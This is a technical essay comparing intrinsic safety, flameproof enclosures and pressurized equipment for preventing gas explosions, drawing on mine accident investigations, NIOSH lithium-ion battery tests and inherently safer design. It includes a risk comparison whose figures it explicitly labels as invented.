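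The study also doesn't allow a comparison of the three methods. It left out pressurized equipment because relatively few units are in use and because the institute considered its primary protection fail-safe. The questionnaire covered intrinsically safe equipment, but the institute didn't study it further. The institute's reasons were that companies replace this equipment more often, that its electronics are reliable and have built-in redundancy, and that inspectors would be unlikely to recognise ageing without the certification reports and detailed drawings. The last reason would apply even if defects were common, because it concerns how hard they are to find.

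Flameproof boxes are known to rust. Electricity and Control (2022), a trade magazine, describes cast-iron junction boxes as highly susceptible to corrosion, especially where the flame paths are unprotected, and shows a failed box from a Zone 1 area. One photograph is enough to show that this can happen, but not to estimate how often.

Some defects are present before equipment is installed. In January 2017, HSE warned users that four series of Hadar light fittings, sold as hazardous-area equipment, might ignite a flammable atmosphere, according to the alert reproduced in Heating and Process' *Hadar Lighting*. A site inspector could check that such a fitting was clean, tight and correctly labelled and still miss a defect in the product itself.

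### What a sample can miss

A large plant can have thousands of items of equipment, so operators sometimes inspect only a sample in detail. HSE accepts sampling for finding corrosion, vibration damage and design weaknesses, which tend to affect similar equipment in similar places, but not for finding random faults such as loose connections.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 junction boxes have a loose connection. A random sample of 50 has about a 60% chance of containing none of them. If the sample does contain one, the technician can tighten it, but the other nine are probably still loose. Corrosion that affected 400 of the boxes would almost certainly appear in a sample of that size.

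HSE therefore attaches conditions to sampling. Someone must have inspected every item before it went into service, and the operator needs a complete inventory. If the sample reveals faults, the operator must inspect a larger one, and if that also reveals faults, the whole population may be suspect. The inspection standard of the time advised against leaving more than three years between periodic inspections without consulting an expert.

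In 2013, the IEC added separate inspection tables for light fittings, heating systems and motors to its standard. Until then, the tables had covered only the general types of protection. The change makes sense, because a checklist for flameproof joints does not include checking a light fitting for a worn-out tube.

### An explosion in a drains tank

HSE's notice *Explosion protected electrical heaters* (2009) describes an explosion in an open drains tank on an offshore installation. The tank held oily water and an electric heater certified for hazardous areas. The metal sheath around the heating element had corroded and exposed the live conductor. HSE had not finished its investigation when it issued the notice, but it thought this fault had led to the ignition.

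In this explosion, the ignition spread into the tank, which is much more serious than a corroded sheath found during maintenance. The certificate gave no protection because it described a heater with an intact sheath. The salt water in the tank was likely to corrode the sheath, and the oil in the water could give off flammable vapour.

Keeping such a heater under water would prevent a damaged section from igniting vapour above the surface. HSE suggests mounting heaters horizontally and, where necessary, switching them off automatically when the liquid level falls. It also found that operators did not always have a complete list of their heaters. Without one, they can overlook heaters during inspections and cannot calculate a failure rate.

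### What mine investigators found

Explosion-proof equipment is easy to blame for an explosion that happens near it. In April 2010, an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia. The mine's shearer, a large machine that cuts coal from a long face, had its electrical controls in an explosion-proof enclosure and also used intrinsically safe circuits and sensors.

MSHA measured all the accessible flame paths on the shearer's explosion-proof enclosures and found no excessive openings. The electrical cables were undamaged. The following January, Safety+Health's *MSHA links Upper Big Branch explosion to methane, coal dust* reported officials' preliminary finding that sparks from the shearer might have ignited methane. The machine's water sprays should have controlled sparks and coal dust, but some were missing or not working properly. Coal dust then probably turned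 a small ignition into a massive explosion.

If the cutting tool did ignite the gas, better electrical protection would have made no difference. The accident would still belong in the record of mine explosions, but not as a failure of the machine's explosion-proof enclosures or intrinsically safe circuits.

Miners can also bring their own ignition sources. Investigators of a 1977 methane explosion concluded that poor ventilation had let the gas build up and a cigarette lighter had ignited it. The force of the explosion travelled about 3,500 feet (just over 1 km). MSHA took part in the investigation, which also included tests of the miners' cap lamps, the battery-powered lights worn on their helmets.

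Investigators routinely ran tests like these. After a 1981 explosion at Grundy, MSHA tested cap lamps, a methane detector and a mine telephone. After another explosion that April, it studied whether a methane monitor's sensing elements could cause an explosion. At Homer City in 1983, it examined a mine telephone and a conveyor belt's control switch. Investigators were willing to suspect small, low-powered devices, which is relevant to the claim that none of them has ever caused an explosion.

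### Has intrinsically safe equipment ever caused an explosion?

Sellers of intrinsically safe equipment often say that nobody has ever traced an explosion to it. They have a commercial interest in that claim, so it needs a safety record to support it.

The best record comes from coal mining. *A Comparison of U.S. Mining Industry Criteria for Intrinsically Safe Apparatus*, by Homce, Waynert and colleagues, reports NIOSH's first comparison of MSHA's rules with those based on IEC's standards. The comparison covered only portable devices and was inconclusive. MSHA's rules looked stricter on 28 topics, 11 of them substantive, but that did not show whether they were safer in practice, so the researchers also looked at what had happened in mines.

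Research that Homce and colleagues finished in 2012 turned up no known case of an MSHA-approved intrinsically safe device igniting gas or dust in an underground US mine since MSHA adopted its criteria in 1995. A former manager at an Australian government testing station and members of the national standards committee knew of none in Australia since the country adopted the IEC standard in 2000. A former standards official in South Africa knew of none there since the country finished adopting the standard in 2005.

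They also estimated how much the devices were used, by multiplying the number of miners, the hours they worked and the number of devices each carried:

| Country | Year | Device-hours underground |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2010 | 270 million |
| Australia | 2011 | 20 million |
| South Africa | 2010 | 13 million |

NIOSH reasonably concludes from these records that both sets of rules are effective. It would be harder to show that they are equally effective. If use in Australia and South Africa had stayed at these levels throughout, the two countries would have accumulated about 330 million device-hours. Even with no ignitions in that time, the true rate could be as high as one per 110 million device-hours, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the devices in US mines would cause two or three ignitions a year.

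Most of these hours also did not test the devices' protection, because the surrounding air was not explosive. Suppose an explosive mixture surrounded a device for one hour in every 100,000. The 270 million hours in the US would include only 2,700 hours in explosive gas, and even an unprotected device might not spark in any of them. Ventilation and methane monitoring are partly responsible for the safety record. Homce and colleagues note that their comparison does not account for differences in mining methods, the amount of methane or a country's wider approach to explosion protection.

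The Australian and South African results depend on what a few well-placed people knew. They would probably have heard of a disaster, but they might never have heard of a small flash that burned itself out. A spark of less than a millijoule may also leave no mark on a wire, so "no known ignition" is more accurate than "no ignition".

A record without explosions doesn't prove that every product met the rules. Underwriters Laboratories once tested a group of products for the US Bureau of Mines against several sets of requirements for intrinsic safety, and none fully complied with all of them, as the laboratory interpreted the texts. A product can fail on a small detail that would never cause an ignition, so these results don't show that the products were unsafe. But they suggest that the lack of explosions may be partly due to safety margins and to explosive gas rarely being present.

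The claim has an older counterexample if it covers every circuit that people thought had too little energy to ignite gas. Miners used to ring a signal bell by connecting two bare wires with a metal tool. People assumed the system was safe in gas because its voltage and current were so low. After two major explosions, an investigation of the bell circuits led engineers to limit the circuits' energy further, and they called the result intrinsic safety.

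Such a circuit can be dangerous because the bell's electromagnet stores energy. A coil of 0.1 henry carrying 0.2 A holds 2 millijoules, nearly seven times the minimum ignition energy of methane. When the miner lifted the tool, some of the energy in a coil like this could have gone into a spark.

Defenders of the claim can fairly answer that these circuits predate the method and would fail its tests today, but that answer makes the claim partly true by definition. If a device ignites gas because someone fitted the wrong battery or connected it to the wrong barrier, defenders can say it was no longer intrinsically safe. A maker of flameproof boxes could equally say that no box with a sound joint and all its bolts has ever let a flame out.

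The evidence supports a narrower claim, that no approved portable device is known to have caused an ignition in the coal mines of three countries over periods of 7 to 17 years. Homce and colleagues left out fixed systems with long cables, such as the gas plant's level sensor, so the claim doesn't cover them. They also left out explosion-proof equipment, so the study can't show that intrinsic safety has the better record.

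### Why the counts can't rank the methods

A simple count would probably show the most explosions in flameproof enclosures, partly because of the equipment they house. A motor starter in a flameproof enclosure arcs in normal use, while a level sensor behind an energy-limiting barrier may never spark, so the count would reflect differences in equipment as much as differences in protection method.

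The number of devices also matters. Suppose a company has 900 flameproof boxes and 100 pressurized cabinets, and has had three explosions involving the boxes and none involving the cabinets. If a cabinet were as dangerous as a box, the company would expect only a third of an explosion among its cabinets in the same period. The chance of seeing none would be about 72%, so the cabinets' record would be very weak evidence that they are safer.

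Even the number of devices isn't quite the right denominator. Level ia circuits can work in Zone 0, while most flameproof boxes are in places where gas is much rarer. A fair comparison would need the hours each kind of equipment spent in explosive gas, which plants do not normally measure.

Successes are also hard to count. If gas explodes inside the motor starter and the box contains the flame, the operator may not find out until someone opens it. Nobody will know if two wires touch in gas and the barrier keeps the spark too weak to ignite it. A pressurized cabinet, however, sounds an alarm or shuts down when its air supply fails, so its operator could record how often it lost its protection.

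After a large explosion, the evidence may be damaged or missing. Heat can melt a terminal, and the blast can pull apart a cable or bend a cover that had been sound. Investigators then have to work by elimination. Nine months after the Upper Big Branch explosion, officials had not determined the ignition source, even though they had the shearer and could measure its enclosures.

NIOSH found it very difficult to compare methods without also considering ventilation, gas monitoring and maintenance. The records described here do not provide comparable ignition rates for intrinsic safety, flameproof enclosures and pressurization. Homce and colleagues come closest to a rate for one of these methods, but their denominator is hours underground rather than hours in gas.

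Defect rates would be easier to obtain. HSE already advises operators to record every fault found during inspections and repairs, give it a code and look for trends. If companies used the same codes and pooled the results with their equipment inventories, they could at least compare how often each method's protection was defective. They would have to open the boxes, test the interlocks and check the barriers against the drawings, because otherwise methods whose defects are harder to see would appear more reliable than they are.

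## What happens when the equipment holds energy the standards did not count?

Equipment in perfect condition can still ignite gas if the standard it meets does not count all the energy inside it. The miners' signal bells met the voltage limit of their time, but that limit did not account for the energy stored in the bell's coil. Investigators identified a similar circuit as the source of a fatal explosion at the Bedwas colliery in Wales in 1912. Senghenydd, another Welsh colliery, still had such a circuit in 1913, when an explosion there killed 439 men and boys and one rescuer. The circuit was a suspected source of that explosion, according to *Internal short circuit and accelerated rate calorimetry tests of lithium-ion cells* (2016), by the NIOSH engineers Dubaniewicz and DuCarme.

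Lithium-ion batteries have brought the problem back on a much larger scale. A charged cell about the size of a finger (2.2 amp-hours at 3.7 V) holds about 29 kilojoules, roughly 100 million times the minimum ignition energy of methane.

### A short circuit the resistor cannot reach

Suppose the gas plant replaced its level sensor's cable with a battery and a radio. The designer could put a resistor at the battery's terminals to keep the current small if wires touched anywhere beyond it, but a short circuit inside a cell would bypass the resistor.

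A typical cylindrical cell contains two long electrodes, rolled up with a thin film called a separator between them and soaked in a flammable liquid. In three cells that Dubaniewicz and DuCarme measured, the separator was 25 to 40 micrometres thick. If something pierces the separator, current flows straight from one electrode to the other and heats that spot. Above a certain temperature, the electrodes react with the liquid and produce more heat. If the cell cannot lose this heat fast enough, the reactions speed up until the cell releases hot gas or flame. This process is called thermal runaway.

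Some electrode materials also release oxygen as they break down, so the reaction can continue without air. The total heat can be six to ten times the electrical energy stored in the cell, according to a German doctoral thesis on lithium-ion batteries in flameproof enclosures (Spörhase, 2025, *Sicherheitstechnische Einordnung von thermisch durchgehenden Lithium-Ionen-Batterien in druckfesten Kapselungen*).

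NIOSH became concerned after an MSHA-approved cap lamp with a lithium-ion battery caught fire in an office building at the institute's research mine in Pittsburgh. The lamp was new and was charging overnight on a wooden pallet. It spattered melted plastic across the office. Dubaniewicz and DuCarme report no sign of misuse and no definite cause in *Are Lithium Ion Cells Intrinsically Safe?* They add that MSHA was investigating another lithium-ion cap lamp that had caught fire in an underground coal mine.

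No approved portable device is known to have ignited gas in a US coal mine. The office fire doesn't contradict that finding, because there was no gas in the office, but it does make the record less reassuring.

### The plastic wedge

The intrinsic safety standards did recognise that lithium cells can explode, and they addressed the risk by accepting cells that passed a general battery standard, such as UL 1642. In UL 1642's crush test, two flat plates squeeze the cell until the force reaches 13 kilonewtons, about the weight of 1.3 tonnes. The test stops there even if the cell has not short-circuited, and the cell passes if it does not explode or catch fire.

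Dubaniewicz and DuCarme replaced one plate with a 90-degree plastic wedge, which concentrates the force along a line. Other laboratories had used metal nails, but a nail can carry heat and current away from the short circuit, making the cell look safer than it is. The researchers put the press in a 20-litre chamber containing 6.5% methane in air and heated it to 40 °C, the usual upper limit for intrinsically safe equipment. They set the wedge to go about two-thirds of the way through the cell. If the cell didn't ignite the gas, they lit it with a heating element to confirm that it was explosive.

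The table also includes the tests that the same researchers published in 2016.

| Cell | Where it came from | Crushed with | Ignitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LG Chem, cobalt oxide | A distributor | Flat plates, 25 °C | 0 of 10 |
| LG Chem, cobalt oxide | A distributor | Wedge, 40 °C | 4 of 7 |
| A123, iron phosphate | The manufacturer | Wedge, 40 °C | 0 of 10 |
| Metal oxide | Approved cap lamps | Wedge, 40 °C | 3 of 10 |
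| Metal oxide | Approved dust monitors | Wedge, 40 °C | 0 of 20 |
| K2, iron phosphate | The manufacturer | Wedge, 40 °C | 0 of 10 |

The flat plates compressed the LG Chem cells by only about 18%. Seven of the ten showed no drop in voltage, and the other three lost at most 22 millivolts. These cells passed because the test barely short-circuited them, so their passing is little evidence of how they behave when a short circuit does occur. The wedge short-circuited every cell, and the four that ignited the gas did so at less than half the force of the standard test.

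The comparison isn't perfect, because the wedge tests were also 15 °C warmer and a warm cell goes into runaway more easily. But temperature can't explain why the plates didn't cause a serious short circuit.

The difference between the LG Chem and A123 cells is unlikely to be luck. If both were equally dangerous, a result this lopsided would occur only about 1.5% of the time. A difference is also expected because iron phosphate reacts less strongly than cobalt oxide. Still, at 95% confidence, ten tests without an ignition are consistent with a chance of ignition as high as about 1 in 4.

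### Cells from approved equipment

The tests of the LG Chem cells are open to objection because the cells were seven years old and came from a distributor. Their model was listed on a certificate for the type of cap lamp that caught fire, but the cells themselves had never been in a lamp. For the 2016 tests, Dubaniewicz and DuCarme took cells out of cap lamps and personal dust monitors that MSHA had approved as intrinsically safe. The cap lamp cells ignited the gas in three of ten tests.

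The dust monitor cells ignited nothing, even in the ten tests run while they were charging. Their voltage recovered after the first short circuit, which suggests that they have a separator designed to shut off the current when it gets hot. Both products had passed the same approval process, so approval did not separate a cell that could ignite methane from one that seemed unlikely to.

Driving a wedge deep into a cell is harsh treatment, but such a fault is plausible in a mine, where the roof can fall on equipment. The 2001 explosion disaster at the Jim Walter Resources No. 5 mine involved a battery that a roof fall had damaged. Dubaniewicz and DuCarme also note that the crush is a single foreseeable fault, whereas the strictest level of intrinsic safety accounts for two. The tests show what can happen once a cell short-circuits internally, but not how often cells do so in use.

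### More gas than the box has room for

If limiting the current can't make a cell safe, a designer might put it in a flameproof enclosure instead. The 2014 edition of IEC's flameproof standard permits this for several types of lithium cell. In an ordinary gas explosion, the amount of fuel and air the enclosure can hold limits the pressure. But a cell in thermal runaway adds new gas, so the pressure depends on how much battery there is per litre of free space.

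NIOSH heated single cells in sealed steel canisters and measured the pressure. In the study by Dubaniewicz and colleagues that also described MSHA's pressure rules, an iron phosphate cell with only 3 millilitres of free space around it reached 294 bar and burst its canister. *Comparison of thermal runaway pressures within sealed enclosures* (Dubaniewicz, Barone and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with nickel manganese cobalt (NMC) cells, a type used in mining vehicles. One reached about 231 bar even with 92.5 millilitres of free space.

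The iron phosphate cell would need free space of about 34 times its own volume to keep the pressure below MSHA's threshold of 125 psi (8.6 bar). The NMC cell would need about 287 times its volume, which is 4.7 litres for a 16.5-millilitre cell.

A cell that resists thermal runaway can still produce more pressure than other cells once runaway begins. The 2016 study also included heating one cell of each type in a 353-millilitre chamber filled with nitrogen. The dust monitor cell, which had never ignited gas in the crush tests, produced the highest pressure of the three, 21 bar. The cap lamp cell reached 20 bar and the iron phosphate cell 18 bar. All were well above the 10.3 bar that US rules require an explosion-proof enclosure to withstand.

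A flameproof enclosure is designed to contain a gas explosion but not the runaway, which the explosion could also start. Dubaniewicz and DuCarme warn that the explosion might heat the cells enough to trigger it, and might disable the electronics that protect the battery.

### Thirty-nine cells in an approved enclosure

*Explosion-Proof Enclosure Failure to Contain a Lithium-Ion Battery Thermal Runaway* (Dubaniewicz, 2025) tested a whole battery in a real enclosure. The battery had 39 NMC cells and held 429 watt-hours, about as much as an electric bicycle battery. The enclosure was an MSHA-approved steel box with a bolted aluminium cover and a 2.9 cm flame path. Before the test, a 0.05 mm gauge would not fit anywhere in the cover joint, so the joint was within the 0.1 mm gap that US rules allow. A 240-watt heater lay on top of the battery. There was no methane inside or outside the box.

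After about 50 minutes, thermal runaway began and spread through all 39 cells. The pressure rose to more than 48 bar (700 psi), over four and a half times the minimum that such a box must withstand. Jets of flame came out of the cover joint in several places. A sensor on the outside of the joint recorded 1,097 °C, higher than any sensor inside the box recorded. Dubaniewicz attributes this to flammable gas from the cells, which had little oxygen inside the box but burned when it reached the air outside.

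The pressure also bent the enclosure. Several gaps in the cover joint exceeded 0.1 mm, although the bolts were still tight. The bottom plate bulged by about 4 mm across a width of 18.7 cm, where the rules allow about 0.6 mm.

The volume of gas explains most of this. NIOSH had measured 0.66 litres of gas per watt-hour for these cells, so the battery produced about 283 litres. The box had 4.87 litres of free space, so the gas would have filled it about 58 times at room temperature and atmospheric pressure. In a perfectly sealed box, that much gas would raise the pressure by about 58 bar before counting any heat. With heat, the curve from the canister tests gives about 190 bar for this ratio of free space to battery. Leakage through the joint and cooling by the walls reduced the pressure to roughly a quarter of that, which was still far too high.

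This was a single test, and a different battery or a roomier enclosure could give another result. Dubaniewicz had drilled three holes in the enclosure for sensors, which invalidated its approval, though the flames he saw came from the cover joint. The heater warmed several cells at once, as an external short circuit might, and a fault in a single cell could spread differently. No methane surrounded the enclosure, so the test did not show mine gas igniting, but under US rules the escape of flame is already a failure.

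A single test can show that approval for methane explosions doesn't guarantee that a box will withstand thermal runaway in a battery small enough to fit inside it, but not how often such boxes would fail. Spörhase describes a second case, a safety test for a car manufacturer, in which the runaway of a 40 amp-hour cell destroyed a flameproof enclosure that had earlier withstood 50 bar. At her typical figure of two to three litres of gas per amp-hour, the cell would have produced a volume of gas 24 to 35 times the enclosure's free space of 3.4 litres.

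### Gas explosions as a substitute for battery tests

Testing enclosures with real batteries is destructive and complex, so Peschel, Spörhase and colleagues proposed in 2025 that laboratories use a gas explosion to reproduce the pressure load of a thermal runaway. The idea came from a project at PTB, the German metrology institute. According to PTB's *When lithium-ion batteries “escalate”*, the load on the enclosure rose in proportion to the energy in the system, whether a battery or an explosive gas had supplied it. The load also depended on the area of the inner walls, which absorb heat.

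Dubaniewicz objects that these gas explosions reached only about 5 bar, and that the method ignores the gas a battery generates. Compressing the mixture before igniting it may solve the first problem by raising the peak pressure, and IEC already lets laboratories do this in strength tests. Since a methane explosion multiplies the starting pressure by about eight, a mixture at 6 bar could reach the pressure of the NIOSH test.

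The second objection is harder to answer. A gas explosion is usually over within a second and leaves a fixed amount of burnt gas, but a battery can keep producing gas as runaway spreads from cell to cell, and some of that gas can still burn when it leaves the box. Testing with a gas explosion could show whether the walls and bolts are strong enough, but it may not show whether the joint can cool what comes out. In the NIOSH test, both the walls and the joint failed. Until someone shows that a gas explosion reproduces a battery's flow through the joint, it would be safer to use it only to test strength, and to test the joint with a real battery.

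### Arcs in mine enclosures

Flameproof enclosures in mines also hold switchgear that can feed a very large current into a fault. A resistor in the supply's earth connection limits the current when a live conductor touches earth, but not when an arc forms between two phases, the supply's separate live conductors. *Arc faults in underground electrical enclosures* (2018), an article by the Australian equipment manufacturer Ampcontrol, gives the example of a 480-volt system with a fault current of 20,000 amps. If the arc lasts 0.2 seconds, it releases 1.92 megajoules (480 V × 20,000 A × 0.2 s). This is a high estimate, because a real arc would not get the full supply voltage and fault current at the same time.

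Burning the most energetic mixture of methane and air releases about 3.3 kilojoules per litre, so the arc would release as much energy as a gas explosion in a box of about 600 litres. In a 100-litre box, the arc would release nearly six times as much energy as the gas. The arc can also burn without gas, and it continues until something cuts the current.

Australian researchers studied these faults in the 1990s, and their results seem at first to conflict. According to Ampcontrol, the studies suggested that typical flameproof enclosures could generally withstand arcs at the power levels then expected. But the first stage of one series, by Birtwhistle and Byers in 1990, found that an arc could rupture an enclosure or make it eject glowing material. Three-phase faults and burning coal dust made this more likely, and the power system's protection was unlikely to act in time to keep the pressure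 acceptable.

Both findings can be true, because the pressure depends on the fault current, the duration and the size of the box. In *Modelling of Methane Explosions and Fault Arcing in Flameproof Mining Enclosures*, Crisp and Birtwhistle (1996) calculated the pressure by assuming that all the arc's energy heats the gas and is lost only when gas escapes through the flame paths. They compared their results with measurements on flameproof equipment and examined how the joint's initial width affects the pressure. In such a model, a wider joint relieves more pressure. But a narrower joint cools a flame better, so a designer can't simply widen the gap to protect against arcs.

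The reassuring result is also out of date. Ampcontrol says that fault currents are much higher than they were then, operating voltages have risen from about 1,000 volts to as much as 11,000, and closer machining and rubber seals let less gas escape. Computer-aided design has also removed some of the spare strength that older boxes had. The company has a commercial interest in mines reviewing their equipment, and it acknowledges that arcs between phases are rare. But its reasons for doubting the old margins are sound, and it lists both the present margins and the frequency of arcs as unknown.

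Its suggested remedies include barriers between phases, fuses, faster circuit breakers and light sensors that detect an arc. Several of these limit the current or how long it flows. A flameproof enclosure for high-power switchgear therefore depends partly on limiting the arc's energy to what the enclosure can contain.

### How the standards have responded

The NIOSH crush tests had some effect on the rules for intrinsic safety. Dubaniewicz and DuCarme reported that by 2016 their recommendations had influenced revisions of the US versions of IEC's standards, and that IEC had earlier set up a working group on cells and batteries. They also wanted equipment with similar cells to undergo an appropriate internal short-circuit test, in gas and at a suitable temperature.

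For flameproof enclosures, the IEC chose to prevent thermal runaway rather than require the enclosure to withstand it. According to Spörhase, a battery may contain only cells of one type from one manufacturer, connected in series, and a safety device must stop the charging if the voltage gets too high. Cells above 1.5 amp-hours, or larger than 1% of the free space, need further protection. A battery that meets these conditions can be any size. The conditions address electrical misuse but can't rule out a defect inside a cell.

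How much this matters depends on how often cells fail. Spörhase cites estimates ranging from less than one in a million to less than one in 40 million. She also cites an aircraft battery whose certification assumed one failure in 10 million flight hours. Three events occurred in the first 250,000 hours, about 120 times the assumed rate.

In 2025, Dubaniewicz wrote that the eighth edition of the IEC's flameproof standard provided no criteria for assessing thermal runaway. National committees were still voting on that edition in September 2026, so the published text may differ. According to Dubaniewicz and colleagues, the US still had no established test in 2022 for the pressure from a battery failure.

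The engineering solutions are further along than the rules. NIOSH suggests keeping a runaway from spreading between cells and venting the gas through a flame arrestor, a device whose many narrow passages cool the gas. A NIOSH contractor successfully tested a small prototype, but Dubaniewicz says the arrestors still need research. His 2025 paper also mentions the planned closure of the NIOSH division in Pittsburgh that ran the 39-cell test.

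### What each method has to know in advance

Each method lets the designer ignore some things and depends on knowing others.

| Method | What the designer can leave unknown | What the designer has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic safety | When gas will be present, and where a wire will break or touch another | Every source and store of energy, and every fault that could release it |
| Flameproof enclosure | Which part will ignite the gas, and when | The greatest pressure and heat that anything in the box could produce, and which gas surrounds it |
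| Pressurized enclosure | Which parts spark or get hot in normal operation | Every source of gas inside, and every part that stays live or hot after shutdown |

For intrinsic safety, the size of an overlooked energy store hardly matters. A signal bell's coil with 2 millijoules and a lithium cell with 29 kilojoules can both ignite methane. The designer therefore needs a complete inventory of energy stores, and even a listed component can defeat the method if it has an internal fault.

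A flameproof enclosure needs only an upper limit, so it can tolerate some unplanned energy. If the box in the 2025 test had held one cell instead of 39, it would have had about 5.5 litres of free space, more than 330 times the cell's volume. The curve from the canister tests then gives a pressure of about 7.5 bar above atmospheric, close to that of a methane explosion. The walls would probably have held, though nobody has tested whether the joint would have stopped the flame.

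But the upper limit has to be right, and it can change even when the enclosure doesn't. A larger transformer in a mine raises the possible fault current in the enclosures it supplies, but their certification is still based on a methane explosion.

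## Is preventing ignition safer than containing an explosion?

Chemical engineers generally prefer removing a hazard to controlling it, which seems to favour the level sensor over the motor starter, because the sensor cannot ignite gas while its circuit is in order. Whenever gas gets into the starter's box, the starter can set off an explosion that the box must contain.

### Removing the hazard

This preference is called inherently safer design, and its best-known advocate was the British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz. In 1974, a cloud of flammable vapour exploded at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England. The plant held a large stock of hot liquid under pressure because most of the raw material passed through without reacting and had to go through again. Kletz dates the systematic study of inherently safer design from that explosion in *Inherently Safer Plants*. He wanted designers to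 ask whether they could use less of a hazardous material, replace it, use it in a milder form or avoid the operation altogether before they added equipment to control the hazard.

One of his examples is a helium purifier that passes the gas over very cold carbon. If the helium contains more oxygen than nitrogen, the carbon takes up the oxygen and the mixture can explode. Silica gel purifies helium less efficiently, but it does not burn, so this explosion cannot happen even if operators run the plant badly.

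Kletz also mentions limiting the available energy as a way to limit a hazard's effects without adding anything on, which sounds very like intrinsic safety. He originally called his approach "intrinsically safer". The name later changed to avoid confusion with intrinsically safe electrical equipment, as Dennis Hendershot explains in CEP (2012), a magazine for chemical engineers.

### Where the three methods rank

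Hendershot describes four kinds of safety measure:

- Inherent measures eliminate or greatly reduce the hazard by changing the materials or conditions.
- Passive measures make an accident less likely or less harmful without any device having to act.
- Active measures, such as sprinklers and automatic shutdowns, have to act.
- Procedural measures rely on rules, training and people.

Nuclear Engineering International ranks removing the hazard first, passive protection second and active protection third. The scheme dates from at least 1996, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). Fire insulation is passive, but it can fall off, or someone can remove it for an inspection and not replace it. A water spray is active, so it can also fail because a valve does not open.

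A safety bulletin in CEP calls avoiding a flammable mixture the best protection, which places it above all three electrical methods. Kletz might also have asked whether the plant needs a level sensor. He points out that operators can see the level through the wall of a translucent plastic tank, though he suggests this only for liquids that do not burn.

The pressurized cabinet is clearly an active safeguard, and partly a procedural one where a person times the purge. The flameproof box is passive. Like fire insulation, it doesn't need to be switched on, but a technician can leave part of it off.

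Intrinsic safety is harder to classify. The energy in the sensor's circuit is low only because of a barrier, a device added between the sensor and a supply that could ignite gas, so the low energy is less inherent than it looks. According to CEP, nobody can defeat the safety of an inherently safer design without changing the process itself. A technician can defeat a barrier by fitting the wrong model, and the sensor will still work. A self-contained device with too little energy to ignite gas under any fault would be easier to call inherently safe. The sensor and its barrier are closer to a very good passive system.

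Some engineers would also rank the flameproof box higher. Hendershot asks whether a reactor strong enough to contain a runaway reaction should be classed as inherently safer or passive, and says the label doesn't matter if the design is suitable. The same question applies to a flameproof box.

Measures that work without anyone or anything having to act rank higher. Pressurization, for example, prevents ignition but ranks below a box that allows an explosion inside it. The ranking therefore doesn't show whether prevention is better than containment.

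### The case for containment

A flameproof box lets people use as much power as the job needs. Hendershot notes that a material is sometimes useful because of the same property that makes it hazardous, as with petrol, which has to burn. Similarly, the pump runs on the electricity that could cause ignition, so the practical alternatives to the box are a pressurized cabinet or a starter located elsewhere.

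The box also protects against ignition sources that nobody has identified. Over 30 years, technicians may replace a coil with a different make or leave a terminal loose, and either could invalidate the calculations showing that a circuit is intrinsically safe.

Finally, a laboratory can test a box by setting off the kind of explosion it has to contain, so the result does not depend on whether the designer correctly understood how flames behave in a joint. Testers can also put an intrinsically safe circuit in gas and make it spark, but they must first decide which faults to introduce, so the test cannot reveal the effect of a fault they did not think of.

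Testing has limits here too. The test explosion has to represent the one that could happen in use, and a methane explosion did not do that for a box full of lithium cells. Repeated tests also can't practically prove that failures are extremely rare. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one explosion in a million escapes, a laboratory would need about three million explosions without an escape.

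### An example with invented numbers

In this example, which uses invented figures, gas surrounds the motor starter for 100 hours a year, and its contactor (the switch inside) sparks 10,000 times a year. If the sparks and the gas are unrelated, about 114 sparks a year occur while gas is present (10,000 × 100 ÷ 8,760). If each of those sparks caused an explosion in the box, there would be about 114 explosions a year. The real number would be lower, because fresh gas takes time to get in.

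A sound box has to contain all 114 explosions a year. If it fails once in a million explosions, flame will escape about once every 8,800 years. If a bad joint makes it fail once in ten, flame will escape after about a month on average, and could escape at the first explosion.

Suppose a small relay in an intrinsically safe circuit sparks just as often. Its 114 sparks in gas are harmless until a dangerous fault occurs, such as someone fitting the wrong barrier. If one spark in ten can then ignite the gas, the relay will also cause an explosion about a month after the fault.

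The table adds two more devices. One is the same contactor in a pressurized cabinet whose air supply fails for ten hours a year. Working controls cut the power each time the air supply fails. If the pressure switch is stuck, the contactor keeps sparking, and any spark in gas during those hours is assumed to cause an explosion. The other device is a level sensor whose wires spark only ten times a year, when technicians disconnect them.

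| Device | Sparks a year with gas outside | Average time to an explosion outside, protection sound | Average time, protection defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contactor, flameproof box | 114 | 8,800 years | 1 month |
| Relay, intrinsically safe circuit | 114 | No explosion | 1 month |
| Contactor, pressurized cabinet | 114 | No explosion | 8 years |
| Level sensor, intrinsically safe circuit | 0.11 | No explosion | 88 years |

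Nearly all the risk from the boxes comes from defective ones. If 10 boxes in 1,000 have bad joints, the 990 sound ones together let out a flame about once every nine years, while each bad one lets out a flame about once a month. The operator would gain far more by finding the ten bad boxes than by improving the rest.

The comparison with the relay is closer than it first appears, because both devices need a hidden defect before an explosion is likely and are equally dangerous once they have one. The yearly risk is therefore roughly the rate at which such defects arise. If one box in 100 develops a bad joint each year and one circuit in 1,000 gets the wrong barrier, the circuit is about ten times safer. If the rates are reversed, the box is safer. The failure records do not include these rates for real equipment.

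Intrinsic safety can tolerate more faults than a flameproof enclosure. A circuit rated ia remains safe with two countable faults, whereas one bad joint can be enough to stop an enclosure from containing an explosion. But fitting the wrong barrier can by itself make the circuit unsafe.

The level sensor is much safer than the relay, even though both use the same method, because it rarely sparks. An inspection every three years would probably find the sensor's defect in time, whereas an inspector would have about a month to find the contactor's.

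The figure of 114 is also based on the assumption that sparks occur independently of the presence of gas. If operators stop the pump whenever a gas alarm sounds, the contacts will open and spark when gas is most likely to be there.

### Margins, maintenance and shared causes

Rust or wear usually reduces a flame path's safety margin gradually. A joint for propane that is 0.1 mm too wide breaks the rules but would probably still stop a flame, because the permitted gap is less than half the safe gap. An intrinsically safe circuit can lose its margin gradually, for example if somebody adds too much cable, or all at once, if a mains wire touches it. A pressurized cabinet loses its whole margin when someone opens the door, but its controls should detect that within seconds.

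The safety of a flameproof box depends heavily on how carefully people close it after opening it. Pepperl+Fuchs' *Methods of Protection in Hazardous Locations* (2013) says that a cover can have 30 to 40 bolts. If technicians leave one bolt in 1,000 loose, a 40-bolt cover has about a 4% chance of having at least one loose bolt each time they refit it. The company sells intrinsic safety barriers, so it has a reason to emphasize the drawbacks of flameproof boxes, but this drawback is real. Intrinsically safe circuits need less physical care and more careful record-keeping.

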